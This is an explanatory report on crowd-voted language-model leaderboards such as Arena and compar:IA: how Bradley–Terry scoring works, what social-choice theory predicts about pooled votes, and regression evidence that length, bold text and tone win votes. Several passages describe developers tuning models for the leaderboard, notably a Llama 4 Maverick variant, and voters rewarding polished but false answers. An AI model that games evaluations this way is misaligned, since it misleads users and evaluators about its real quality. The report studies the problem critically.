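# Crowd Preference Arenas for Language Models: Do They Reward Generic Answers over Expert Quality?

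## How preference arenas work and what critics accuse them of

A language model is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that writes text in response to a request. Buyers, investors and the many companies and research groups that build these models want to know which are better. The older way to compare them is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with an answer key. Benchmarks work well for arithmetic and historical facts, but much less well for tasks without an answer key, such as writing a tactful email or a short story.

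A preference arena is a public site that ranks language models by votes instead of checking their answers against an answer key. Voters compare two anonymous model answers and choose one. The best-known arena opened as Chatbot Arena in 2023, was later renamed LMArena, and became Arena in January 2026. Critics say its ranking favours generic answers, meaning those that most voters find acceptable but few knowledgeable readers would rank best. Defenders reply that ordinary users are the right judges of tools made for them.

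### One battle, from prompt to score

A battle is one comparison of two answers to the same prompt, ending in a vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's voters, describes the steps. A visitor types a prompt, and the platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or neither is good. The site names the models only after the vote, so nobody can reward a model for its maker's reputation.

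Visitors write the question, and the site chooses which models answer it. LMArena said in 2025 that it shows two kinds of models more often: new ones, to collect data on them quickly, and ones that voters already rate highly. Some of the models are unreleased and appear under code names. In other modes, people pick models by name and chat with them, but those votes do not count towards the leaderboard.

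Turning millions of such votes into a ranking takes a statistical model, because no two models meet the same opponents equally often. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single strength number and ties differences in strength to the odds of winning. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generators that covers arenas too, writes it this way, with $r_i$ and $r_j$ for the strengths of models $i$ and $j$:

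$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

The models' strengths can't be observed directly, so a form of logistic regression estimates them by finding the values that make the actual votes most probable. Each vote raises the winner's estimated strength and lowers the loser's, and a win over a strong opponent changes the estimates more than a win over a weak one. *Chatbot Arena*, the 2024 paper by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues presenting the platform, describes the published scores as these regression coefficients.

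Arena then stretches the numbers onto a scale that chess players will recognise. Multiplying each strength by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adding a constant gives what we can call Arena points. On that scale, with $R$ for a model's points,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. A 100-point lead means odds of 10 to the power of one quarter, about 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance. Conversely, if only two models existed and one won 640 of 1,000 decisive battles, its fitted rating would be 100 points higher. A small lead says little about any single battle. With a 10-point lead, the chance of winning is 51.4%, so voters would prefer the lower-ranked model almost half the time.

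Three consequences of the formula matter for the dispute. First, only differences between scores are meaningful, since adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction. A high score therefore means that a model wins more often than the others, not that its answers are good. Second, the formula places all models on a single scale of strength. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, whatever the three models are like. Third, all votes count equally, so a vote from someone with little preference counts as much as one from someone who spotted a dangerous error in the losing answer.

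Arena's leaderboard shows each model's score with a margin of uncertainty, the number of votes behind it, and a "rank spread", the range of positions that the uncertainty allows. The margin accounts for sampling error but not for poor judgment by voters, so a thousand careless votes narrow it about as much as a thousand careful ones. Readers can also see separate rankings for particular occupations and for prompts that Arena classes as expert.

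### From student project to $3.1 billion company

Chatbot Arena began at LMSYS, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes as a collaboration of Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. Students and researchers there had trained a chatbot, Vicuna, but had no convincing way to show how it compared with others. In Latent Space's 2024 podcast interview *In the Arena*, co-founder Wei-Lin Chiang recalled that they first put models side by side on a demonstration site, then hid the names and let visitors decide which was better. The arena opened in May 2023. It moved to its own site in September 2024, when LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) said it was ready to "graduate", and it became a company in the spring of 2025.

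The platform has grown steeply since then, from a base of about 3 million votes in April 2025. In June 2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. His vote total did not separate anonymous battles from the rest. In October 2026 the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's report.

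AI developers publicize high rankings. Demis Hassabis announced that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the LMArena leaderboard when he presented the model in May 2025, according to ZDNet Korea. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. If voters systematically prefer certain kinds of answers, developers have strong reasons to cater to those preferences.

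### Who the voters are

Arena's voters are a self-selected crowd, and nobody checks what they know about the subject of the answers. Most information about them comes from the company. In the 2024 interview, the founders called them enthusiasts and early adopters, and Chiang put developers at 20 to 30%. By Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision* (2026), the audience had grown to more than 5 million a month, but Anastasios Angelopoulos still estimated that 25% of users worked in software. He based this on surveys and analysis of the prompts, and warned that surveys have response bias because the people who answer them differ from those who don't. About half of users were logging in, which gives the company some way to follow the same person over time.

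By the company's count, the visitors come from 150 countries, but the mix of languages in their prompts does not match that of the world's population, or even that of internet users. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that the four most common prompt languages were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese in about 136,000 votes that the platform released from April to July 2025. If these are listed in order of frequency, Polish ranks second, which illustrates how uneven self-selection can be.

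Selection also happens after people arrive, because they choose which pairings to vote on. Arena's blog reported in April 2025 that the site had served tens of millions of pairings and collected just over 3 million votes, so most pairings ended without a vote. LMArena tells visitors they need not vote if they are unsure which answer is better. This probably removes some noise, but it may also remove many of the cases where the better answer takes effort to recognise. The published totals are not enough to tell whether it does.

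The founders have openly acknowledged at least part of the problem. In 2024, Angelopoulos conceded that the voters do not reflect the general population, then said, "We represent the people that come and vote." His language in the June 2026 announcement is more ambitious, comparing voting on Arena to democracy as the mechanism by which the company can "represent people". The earlier description is more accurate because Arena, unlike an election, has no defined electorate and lets one person vote many times.

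### The charge

Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with human-made training data and evaluations, makes a blunt case against arenas. In an essay, it compares LMArena to a medical system that ranks doctors by asking average internet users whom they would pick after two seconds of listening. Surge argues that voters skim answers without checking facts, so a developer who wants to climb the leaderboard should make answers longer and add bold headings, bullet points and emojis. In Surge's view, an invented fact won't cost an answer votes as long as the answer has "the aesthetics of competence".

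Surge blames the way the site is set up. It relies on unpaid volunteers, doesn't screen them, and doesn't remove those who keep falling for false answers. Arena adjusts its scores statistically for length and formatting, but Surge thinks no adjustment can produce rigorous results from bad inputs. It concludes that if developers optimise for a measure that rewards well-formatted falsehood, the industry will get models that excel at producing it. Its main example is a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tuned for the leaderboard. Surge also checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

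Surge's essay overstates its evidence in places. Its body includes no timing data to support the two-second figure, and "they're not even trying" is a claim about motives that vote counts can't establish. But its main claim is testable. If Surge is right, length and formatting should predict votes even when the content is equal, and people who check the facts should often disagree with the crowd's choice.

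Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, a paper from the research-participant company Prolific, object to samples made up of "whoever shows up to vote", to judgements based on a single exchange, and to the use of one win rate for everything a person might care about. They want a public sample balanced across demographic groups, rather than a panel of specialists. Surge's complaint is that voters know too little, so a reform that satisfied one of these critics could leave the other's complaint unaddressed.

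*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly alleges that large developers could privately test several unreleased models on the platform and publish only the best result. Angelopoulos disputes several of its factual claims. This dispute is about whether competing companies are treated fairly, and voters could still judge answers poorly even if they were.

### The defence

The founders first argue that much of what people ask of language models has no correct answer. In the 2024 interview, Chiang gave the examples of an email and a story: "there's no ground truth. How do you score them?" He added that people find it hard to give an answer a mark out of ten and easier to say which of two they prefer. In their presentation, Chiang and colleagues openly name the goal as "human satisfaction", and voters can't be wrong about whether they liked an answer.

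Their second argument is for using a crowd rather than experts. *Gaming the Arena* (Sam Hind, 2025), a study of how contests of this kind have spread through AI evaluation, examined LMArena and its makers' public statements. According to ZDNet Korea's account of the paper, co-founder Ion Stoica recalled that the team had asked experts to do the evaluating, but almost all declined for lack of time. Angelopoulos defended the crowd on principle, saying that the world is moving away from treating experts as the final judges of everything and that people can hold valuable opinions without a doctorate. All three founders discussed the same theme in May 2025 with Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that had backed them. The published topics of that interview, *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), include "Why expert-only benchmarks are no longer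 enough".

Stoica's point explains why the arena took the form it did, but it is a weaker reason to keep that form now that paid expert evaluation exists as a business. In *LMArena*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary, Maureen Zhang lists Scale AI among LMArena's competitors. Scale AI's expert-driven SEAL leaderboard serves a different audience, mainly governments and large companies. Angelopoulos's point is stronger, but how far it applies depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for a wedding speech knows better than any professor which draft they would be happy to read aloud, but a person who asks whether two medicines interact does so because they don't know, and may be satisfied by a wrong answer.

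The company's third argument is slightly at odds with its second. LMArena says that its voters include many subject-matter experts, of a kind "you can't hire through labeling firms", who judge answers to their own prompts out of real interest. This is plausible for software, given the share of voters who are developers. If experts are already among the voters, someone could in principle separate their votes from the rest and see whether they rank the models differently. An overall score cannot show this because it combines all the votes.

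### What each side sells

Almost everyone in this argument has a financial stake in it. Surge sells the work of screened annotators and concludes in its essay that unscreened ones are worthless. Prolific sells access to carefully sampled participants and criticizes careless sampling. Scale sells data and expert evaluation. Arena has an equal stake in the opposite conclusion, because its product is its visitors' judgement.

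LMArena also earns its money from companies it ranks. Its paid service, AI Evaluations, started in September 2025, and LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI in its funding announcement as among the labs it works with. Annualised revenue passed $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. Zhang lists this arrangement as a conflict of interest that could lead the company to favour large customers, and TechCrunch asked the founders about neutrality in *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*. According to the 2026 Latent Space episode's summary, Angelopoulos maintains that the public leaderboard runs at a loss as a kind of charity, and that no developer can pay to enter or leave it.

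Such a conflict of interest could bias the rankings towards one customer or another, but it gives no particular reason to expect a bias towards generic answers. Testing for that requires evidence from the votes. Because of the interests involved, a company's private re-reading of a sample it chose should count for less than a result from public vote data, which the other side can recompute.

### Three claims under one complaint

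"Arenas reward generic answers" bundles together three claims, and each could be true without the others.

- **Voters respond to surface features.** Length, layout and a confident tone win votes that the content has not earned. This is a claim about individual votes, and researchers can test it by changing the form of an answer while keeping its substance, or by measuring how far form predicts votes in the existing data.

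- **Pooling votes favours broadly acceptable answers.** Here the fault would lie in the counting. Imagine voters who read every word and ignore the formatting, but who want different things. A model that offends nobody might still finish above models that each delight one group and annoy the rest. Whether it does depends on the voting rule and on how tastes are spread, and better-educated voters would not necessarily change it.

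- **Experts and minorities want something different, and the pooled ranking hides it.** Testing this requires votes from known groups on comparable answers. It could turn out false even if voters love bullet points, because experts might love them too.

A Bradley–Terry score can hide disagreement among voters. Suppose model M beats model N in 70% of battles, which puts M about 147 points ahead. Every voter might prefer M about seven times in ten. Or 70% of voters might always prefer M, while the other 30%, who know the subject, always prefer N. The gap is the same in both cases. In the first, the ranking is a good guide for everyone, but in the second, the voters who know the subject should choose N, and the overall leaderboard wouldn't show that.

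Arenas also need to distinguish experts from minorities whose preferences differ from the majority's. If a pharmacist and a crowd voter disagree about a dose, one of them is mistaken, which is a reason to give some votes more weight. Polish and Chinese speakers may disagree about how formal an answer should be without either group being wrong, and that is a reason to publish more than one ranking.

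Critics often sum this up as "median output", but the term fits badly. If voters reward length and decoration, the winning answers will be unusually long and decorated, which puts them at an extreme. Broad acceptability is closer to the idea of a median. In political science, the option nearest the median voter wins a majority vote when opinions lie along one line and everyone prefers what is nearer to them. But answers differ in accuracy, tone, depth and length, and with several dimensions there is usually no such middle point. As for hidden minorities, the median depends on the population. A crowd in which one person in four writes software has a different median from the general public or a hospital's staff.

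## What the mathematics of pooled votes predicts

The Bradley–Terry formula treats disagreement among voters as random. Voters also disagree because they ask for different things, know different amounts and like different styles. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when voters differ in ways the formula doesn't take into account, fitting it ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they beat the others on average.

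Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for reward models. Developers train these models on people's choices to predict which answer people will prefer, then use them to train chatbots. They call anything that affects a vote but is missing from the data "hidden context", such as who is voting, what they know, or what they care about that day. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, extend the result to arenas, where the options are whole language models instead of single answers. For an arena's overall score, hidden context also includes the prompt, since one number covers both poems and computer code.

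### Why scores follow average wins

At the best-fitting scores, nudging any one of them up or down would not make the recorded votes more probable, which gives an equation for each model $i$:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of votes that model $i$ actually wins against model $j$, and the left side adds up the shares the formula predicts. The predictions for individual pairings may be wrong, but each model's predicted shares must have the same total as its actual shares.

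We can add one half to both sides, as if each model also played itself and won half the time. The left side is then the same increasing function of the score for every model, so a model with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The equation is much older than language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

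The proof assumes that every pair of models meets equally often, that there are enough votes for chance to have no effect, and that each model's score can take any value. It also requires the best-fitting scores to be finite, which they are not if one model never loses. A small penalty on extreme scores keeps them finite.

Arena matches some pairs of models more often than others. The scoring method that Chiang and colleagues published in 2024 corrects for this by giving more weight to votes on rarer pairings, as *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) explains. But visitors also choose which battles to vote on, and reweighting can't correct for that, so Borda count approximates what Arena's scores measure.

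### A compromise can beat the majority's favourite

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequences with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Under Borda count, an option earns one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. Red earns 2 points from each of the first two voters and 1 from each of the other three, for a total of 7. Blue earns 6, all from the three voters who rank it first, and green earns 2.

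So red wins, although three voters in five like blue best. Blue also beats both other colours head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these preferences puts red about 53 Arena points ahead of blue, and the fitted model gets the pairings wrong:

| Pairing | Actual share for the first colour | Share that the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |
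| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |

Red's two shares add up to 140% in both columns, as the theorem requires. But the fit predicts that red usually beats blue, when in fact it usually loses.

Green affects the result even though nobody puts it first. Without green, the five voters would choose blue over red by 3 to 2. Including green helps red because two voters place green above blue and nobody places it above red. Fleisig and colleagues point out that the order of two models in an arena ranking can likewise depend on which other models are on the leaderboard.

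Another example, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, is closer to the dispute about generic answers. Its three options can be called distinctive, safe and dull. 60% of users value the distinctive option at 10, and the rest value it at 0. The safe option is valued at 3 by 90% of users and at 1 by the others, while everyone values the dull one at 2. The distinctive option has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 and 2, and beats each rival with 60% of the vote. But the safe option beats the dull one with 90%, which raises its average win rate to 65%, above the distinctive option's 60%. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the safe option first, although only 30% of users like it best.

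Halpern and colleagues say that Borda count favours broad acceptability over deep support, and repeat the classic criticism that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Two in five voters rank blue last and none rank red last, so red is a sensible choice for a company that must buy one chatbot for all its staff. Someone choosing for themselves has much less reason to care how many other people dislike an option.

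The choice of voting rule seems to have mattered little in early Arena votes. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, a 2023 paper, applied Condorcet methods, which choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, to 33,000 Arena conversations with 20 models. The rankings mostly matched Arena's chess-style ratings at the time, though one method found a cycle among lower-ranked models, a pattern like rock, paper, scissors that a single score per model can't represent. Those 20 models probably differed more in quality than today's leaders do, and reversals are easier when models are close. Still, this is some evidence that replacing Borda count with a majority-based rule, or with maximal lotteries (which would choose blue here), would not by itself change a leaderboard much.

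### Ten experts among a hundred voters

Suppose a hundred people vote on two answers, A and B. Ninety are lay voters, and 55% of them prefer A. The other ten are experts, and nine of them prefer B. A receives 49.5 votes from the lay voters and 1 from the experts, so its share is 50.5% and it leads by about 3 Arena points. Among the experts alone, B leads by about 382 points.

If experts make up a share $x$ of the voters, the two answers tie when

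$$0.55\,(1 - x) + 0.10\,x = 0.50$$

which gives $x = 1/9$. Above that share, B overtakes A:

| Experts among the voters | Pooled result |
|---|---|
| 1% | A leads by 32 points |
| 10% | A leads by 3 points |
| 25% | B leads by 44 points |
| 50% | B leads by 127 points |

The same crowd can therefore judge answers well on one subject and poorly on another. Angelopoulos estimates that a quarter of Arena's users work in software. If they counted as experts and had the preferences in this example, their votes would determine the ranking on coding prompts. Pharmacists are presumably much rarer among the users, so their votes could not determine the ranking on questions about medicines.

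A better voting rule would not make B win. With only two options, Borda count and majority rule always agree, and with ten experts among a hundred voters, the majority chooses A. The result here depends on who votes and how much weight each vote gets, whereas in the colour example it depended on how the votes were counted.

The result also depends on whether Arena averages votes or scores. Suppose that Arena scored each group separately and then averaged the scores in proportion to group size. The lay voters' 35-point preference for A would contribute 31 points, the experts' preference for B would contribute 38, and B would win by 7. Strong agreement counts for less when votes are averaged, because going from 90% to 99% adds only nine votes in a hundred but more than 400 Arena points. The choice between the two averages depends on how much a small group's near-unanimity should count, which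 mathematics alone doesn't determine.

### What a pooled vote leaves out

Vote totals don't show which voters agree with each other. Haghtalab and colleagues demonstrate this with two imaginary electorates and six models, *a* to *f*. In the first electorate, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. The second has ten equal groups with mixed tastes, yet the votes for every pair of models split exactly as they do in the first. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the models *a* to *f* in both cases.

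Suppose that each user tries the top three models. Everyone in the varied electorate finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the divided one find the three models they like least. No statistical method can tell the two electorates apart from pairwise totals alone, however many votes there are. The method would also need several votes from the same person or some information about the voters. The Arena votes that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses lack voter identities, and one person may have cast several of them.

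Pooled votes also don't record how strongly users feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine two options, the first worth 0 to everybody. In one version, half of the users value the second option at +3 and half at −1, averaging +1. In the other version, the values are +1 and −3, averaging −1. The votes split 50–50 both times, so a developer couldn't tell from the data which option does more good on average.

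They also give a more practical example, a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The poorer students need that information badly, but their votes count no more than the others', so training on the votes would make the chatbot mention the grant less.

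Losing this information isn't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry order matches the order of average value when the differences between voters behave like independent noise with the same spread for every option. Problems arise when some options divide people more than others. The researchers also point out that a method sensitive to strong feelings could serve whoever holds the most extreme preferences, which they consider potentially quite dangerous.

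The data also doesn't include voters' reasons. A vote for an answer because it was correct is recorded the same way as a vote for it because it looked thorough.

### When a crowd should be right

The theory so far treats votes as expressions of taste. An older theory treats them as attempts to find the right answer, and its conclusions are much more favorable to crowds. The French mathematician Condorcet, after whom the Condorcet winner is named, published what we now call the jury theorem in 1785. If one of two answers really is better, and each voter independently picks it with a probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

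If each voter is right only 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right 99.9% of the time. A large crowd can usually pick the better answer even if its voters skim, misread and misclick, so long as they lean slightly towards that answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar assumption behind much of AI training, where developers treat conflicting judgements as noisy readings of a single truth. They note that this has worked well on tasks where people largely agree.

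Arena hides the models' names and other people's votes from voters, which helps keep their votes independent. But the theorem also requires voters' mistakes to be unrelated, and people can make the same mistake without communicating.

Suppose voters pick the better answer 70% of the time on seven questions in ten. On the other three, the worse answer contains a confidently stated, attractive error, and voters pick the better answer only 20% of the time. Their average accuracy is 55%. If 1,001 people voted on every question, the majority would almost always be right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the deceptive ones. Its accuracy would therefore be about 70%, and increasing the number of voters to a million would not improve it.

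In an arena, a shared error like this can put the wrong model first. Suppose a careful model gives the better answer in every battle, but its rival sometimes makes errors that voters find attractive. The careful model wins 70% of the ordinary battles but only 20% of those where the rival makes such an error. Once these errors appear in more than 40% of battles, the rival ranks higher, however many people vote.

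The jury theorem thus gives a reason to trust the crowd's vote on questions where most people can recognise the better answer, even if unreliably. It doesn't justify that trust if Surge is right that voters share a weakness for polished falsehoods. It also doesn't apply to a request like a wedding speech, which has no correct answer.

### How well one score fits real votes

Bradley–Terry assumes a single scale, so how often model A beats B and how often B beats C determine how often A should beat C. Researchers can check this prediction against real votes. It follows from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, under which the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available.

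In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction on 1.8 million Arena votes covering 129 models. They expected it to fail for closely related models, because people comparing similar things focus on the few details that differ. The better of two recordings of the same piece of music, for example, should win more often than its general appeal would suggest.

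Arena's votes showed this pattern. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied, which would turn a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The ratio was 1.26 for models of different sizes in the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. For example, the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern. In both sets, similarity in wording and formatting predicted the effect better than similarity in meaning did.

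The assumption is therefore false, but this failure hardly affects the leaderboard. Correcting for it moved no model by more than 8 points, mainly because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The correction covers only one kind of error, however, so a ranking that it leaves unchanged can still hide a split between experts and everyone else.

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't test what happens when a third option appears. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four AI judges and 200 Arena prompts. Adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from the original, raising an unrelated answer's odds against the original by about 10%. When they compared answers within individual prompts, the average effect shrank to about 3% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Pooling different prompts may therefore account for part of the apparent violation.

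Haghtalab and colleagues examined whether the top-ranked models serve all users. Their test, local stability, allows at most one user in $k$ to prefer the same excluded model to all of the top $k$. For a top five, the limit is 20% of users. They simulated users whose tastes clustered around the rankings for Arena's 20 largest prompt categories, using its 20 highest-scoring models. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, Bradley–Terry failed the test for both the top four and the top five. With more variation, it failed only for the top five. With a great deal of variation, it passed at every size because no large group agreed on an excluded model.

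This simulation is weaker evidence than the analysis of real votes. The category rankings come from Arena, but the researchers invented the spread of opinion around them. They also gave each simulated user one fixed ranking, whereas real people ask about different subjects, such as code and recipes. The simulation does show that differences as ordinary as those between prompt categories are enough to leave a sizeable group badly served.

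### Two votes out of 57,477

Rankings can also depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm the result. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped first and second place.

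The two leaders were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly equal scores. In both of the removed votes, one of them had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Such upsets have the most influence because a vote moves the scores roughly in proportion to the gap between its outcome and the predicted one. An AI judge rated both votes atypical. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested that such voters may have misclicked or not been paying attention.

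MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 human judgements (2.74%), compared with 0.003% for Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues suggest that the designed questions and what they describe as expert annotators explain the difference.

Their other results cast doubt on the role of experts. When AI judges replaced the human ones, changing the top-ranked model on MT-bench still required removing 1.67% of judgements. MT-bench also compares only six models, which leaves more room for a clear gap at the top. In professional basketball, where points decide the winner, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top-ranked team, which suggests that a close race is enough to make first place fragile regardless of who judges.

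Huang and colleagues also searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. Their result is a good reason to ignore tiny leads at the top of a leaderboard, but it isn't evidence that voters prefer generic answers.

Pooling can favour such answers in theory, but whether it does on a real arena depends on the voters. If the ten experts in the example had agreed with the other ninety, the pooled result would have matched the experts' choice. To tell whether pooling favours such answers on a given arena, researchers need to know how many voters understand the subject, how far those voters' choices differ from everyone else's, and whether the other voters' mistakes favour the same kind of answer. They can start on the last question by checking which features of an answer go with winning votes.

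## What arena votes go with: length, formatting, tone and vocabulary

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, tied for 6th place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model. The ranking puzzled people who used the models every day. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) traced it partly to presentation. When the arena's team adjusted the scores for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini fell to 11th, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 4th, and xAI's Grok-2 mini dropped from 6th to 18th. The team called the adjustment style control, and later studies of arena votes have borrowed it.

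### How style control works

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts a vote from the strengths of the two models and nothing else. Style control adds a term for each measured difference between the two answers. With $z_f$ for the difference in feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ for its coefficient, the log of model A's odds of beating model B becomes

$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = r_A - r_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f$$

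LMSYS measured each answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted its headings, bold passages and lists. For each measure, it divided the difference between the two answers by their combined total, because 20 extra tokens double an answer of 20 but hardly matter in an answer of 500. It then rescaled the results so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly a typical gap between two answers.

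The regression estimates the coefficients and the models' strengths together. A coefficient of $\gamma$ means that an answer one standard deviation ahead on that feature has its odds of winning multiplied by $e^{\gamma}$. LMSYS's coefficient for length was 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation ahead on length had 28% higher odds of winning. That equals about 43 Arena points, enough to turn an even match into 56 to 44. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031, or 2 to 3% higher odds. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, to 0.111, because long answers contain more lists and the list coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

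The regression can separate a model's strength from its length, even if the model is always wordy, because every model's answers vary in length. It compares battles in which a model ran unusually long with battles in which it ran short, estimates how many extra votes go with extra length, and applies that rate to the lasting differences in length between models. Suppose model X beats model Y 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points, and X's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. At LMSYS's rate, length accounts for 43 of those points. Style control leaves X 27 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 54% of battles between equally long answers.

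Holding length equal in this way also removes the effect of whatever comes with length, including good qualities. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Style control takes away some of the credit that answer deserves. It also doesn't adjust for stylistic features that nobody has measured, such as flattery. Nor can it correct for voters' lack of knowledge, as when two answers have the same length and layout and voters choose the one with an invented fact.

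### Tone, and what Arena adjusts for now

The company extended the method to emojis and tone in April 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative (angry or sarcastic) to very positive (enthusiastic). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. LMArena suspects this is because some prompts, such as "Roast me", ask for insults.

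These raw win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone, because a model can be both strong and cheerful. In the regression, which accounts for the model, tone had a much smaller effect, with coefficients of 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, against 0.238 for length. Emojis had a coefficient of −0.004, so on this evidence they did not win votes once tone, length and formatting were equal, although Surge AI names them among the decorations that do. The adjustment still noticeably lowered some models, including Grok 3 and the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for the leaderboard, and raised Claude 3.7.

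Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking has used the plain Bradley–Terry model by default since August 2025, because the company noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently and wanted to study the difference first.

Since May 2026, Arena's regression has also included terms for two biases unrelated to style. Both appeared in battles that Arena began creating in 2026 by converting some ordinary one-model chats partway through. In those battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if their developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier turns. Length is harder to correct for than either of these biases, because a longer answer may well be better.

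### 137,293 votes on a French government arena

The most detailed study of presentation is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). It analyses 137,293 votes, excluding ties, from French-language battles on compar:IA, which works much like Arena. France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run the platform, which opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas works for it. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so the study measures only the text that was on the screen when the user voted.

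They fitted the statistical model in three stages, using data on 116 language models. The first stage included each formatting feature separately, the second included all five together, and the third added length and several measures of language. The table gives the change in the odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. The last column covers the 127,092 battles that had every measurement.

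| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Most of the formatting figures shrink from left to right, because answers with more of one feature tend to have more of the others. In the final column, the figure for lists is too small to distinguish from zero. Bold text still goes with 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 52.6%.

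On Arena, length mattered far more than bold text, while on compar:IA bold text mattered slightly more. The two studies' coefficients aren't directly comparable, because Zilinskas and colleagues, who studied compar:IA, used the plain difference in tokens and LMSYS used the relative difference. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the battles by length, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones. An extra paragraph changes a short answer much more than a long one, so a single figure for all battles probably understates how much length matters among short answers.

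Vocabulary variety had the strongest positive link with votes in the full model. The team measured it by sliding a 50-word window along each answer and averaging the share of distinct words inside it. They used a window because longer texts repeat more words, and the resulting measure was almost unrelated to length. The link with votes weakened but remained when they removed common function words (+11.7%) or capitalised words, a rough stand-in for names (+13.3%).

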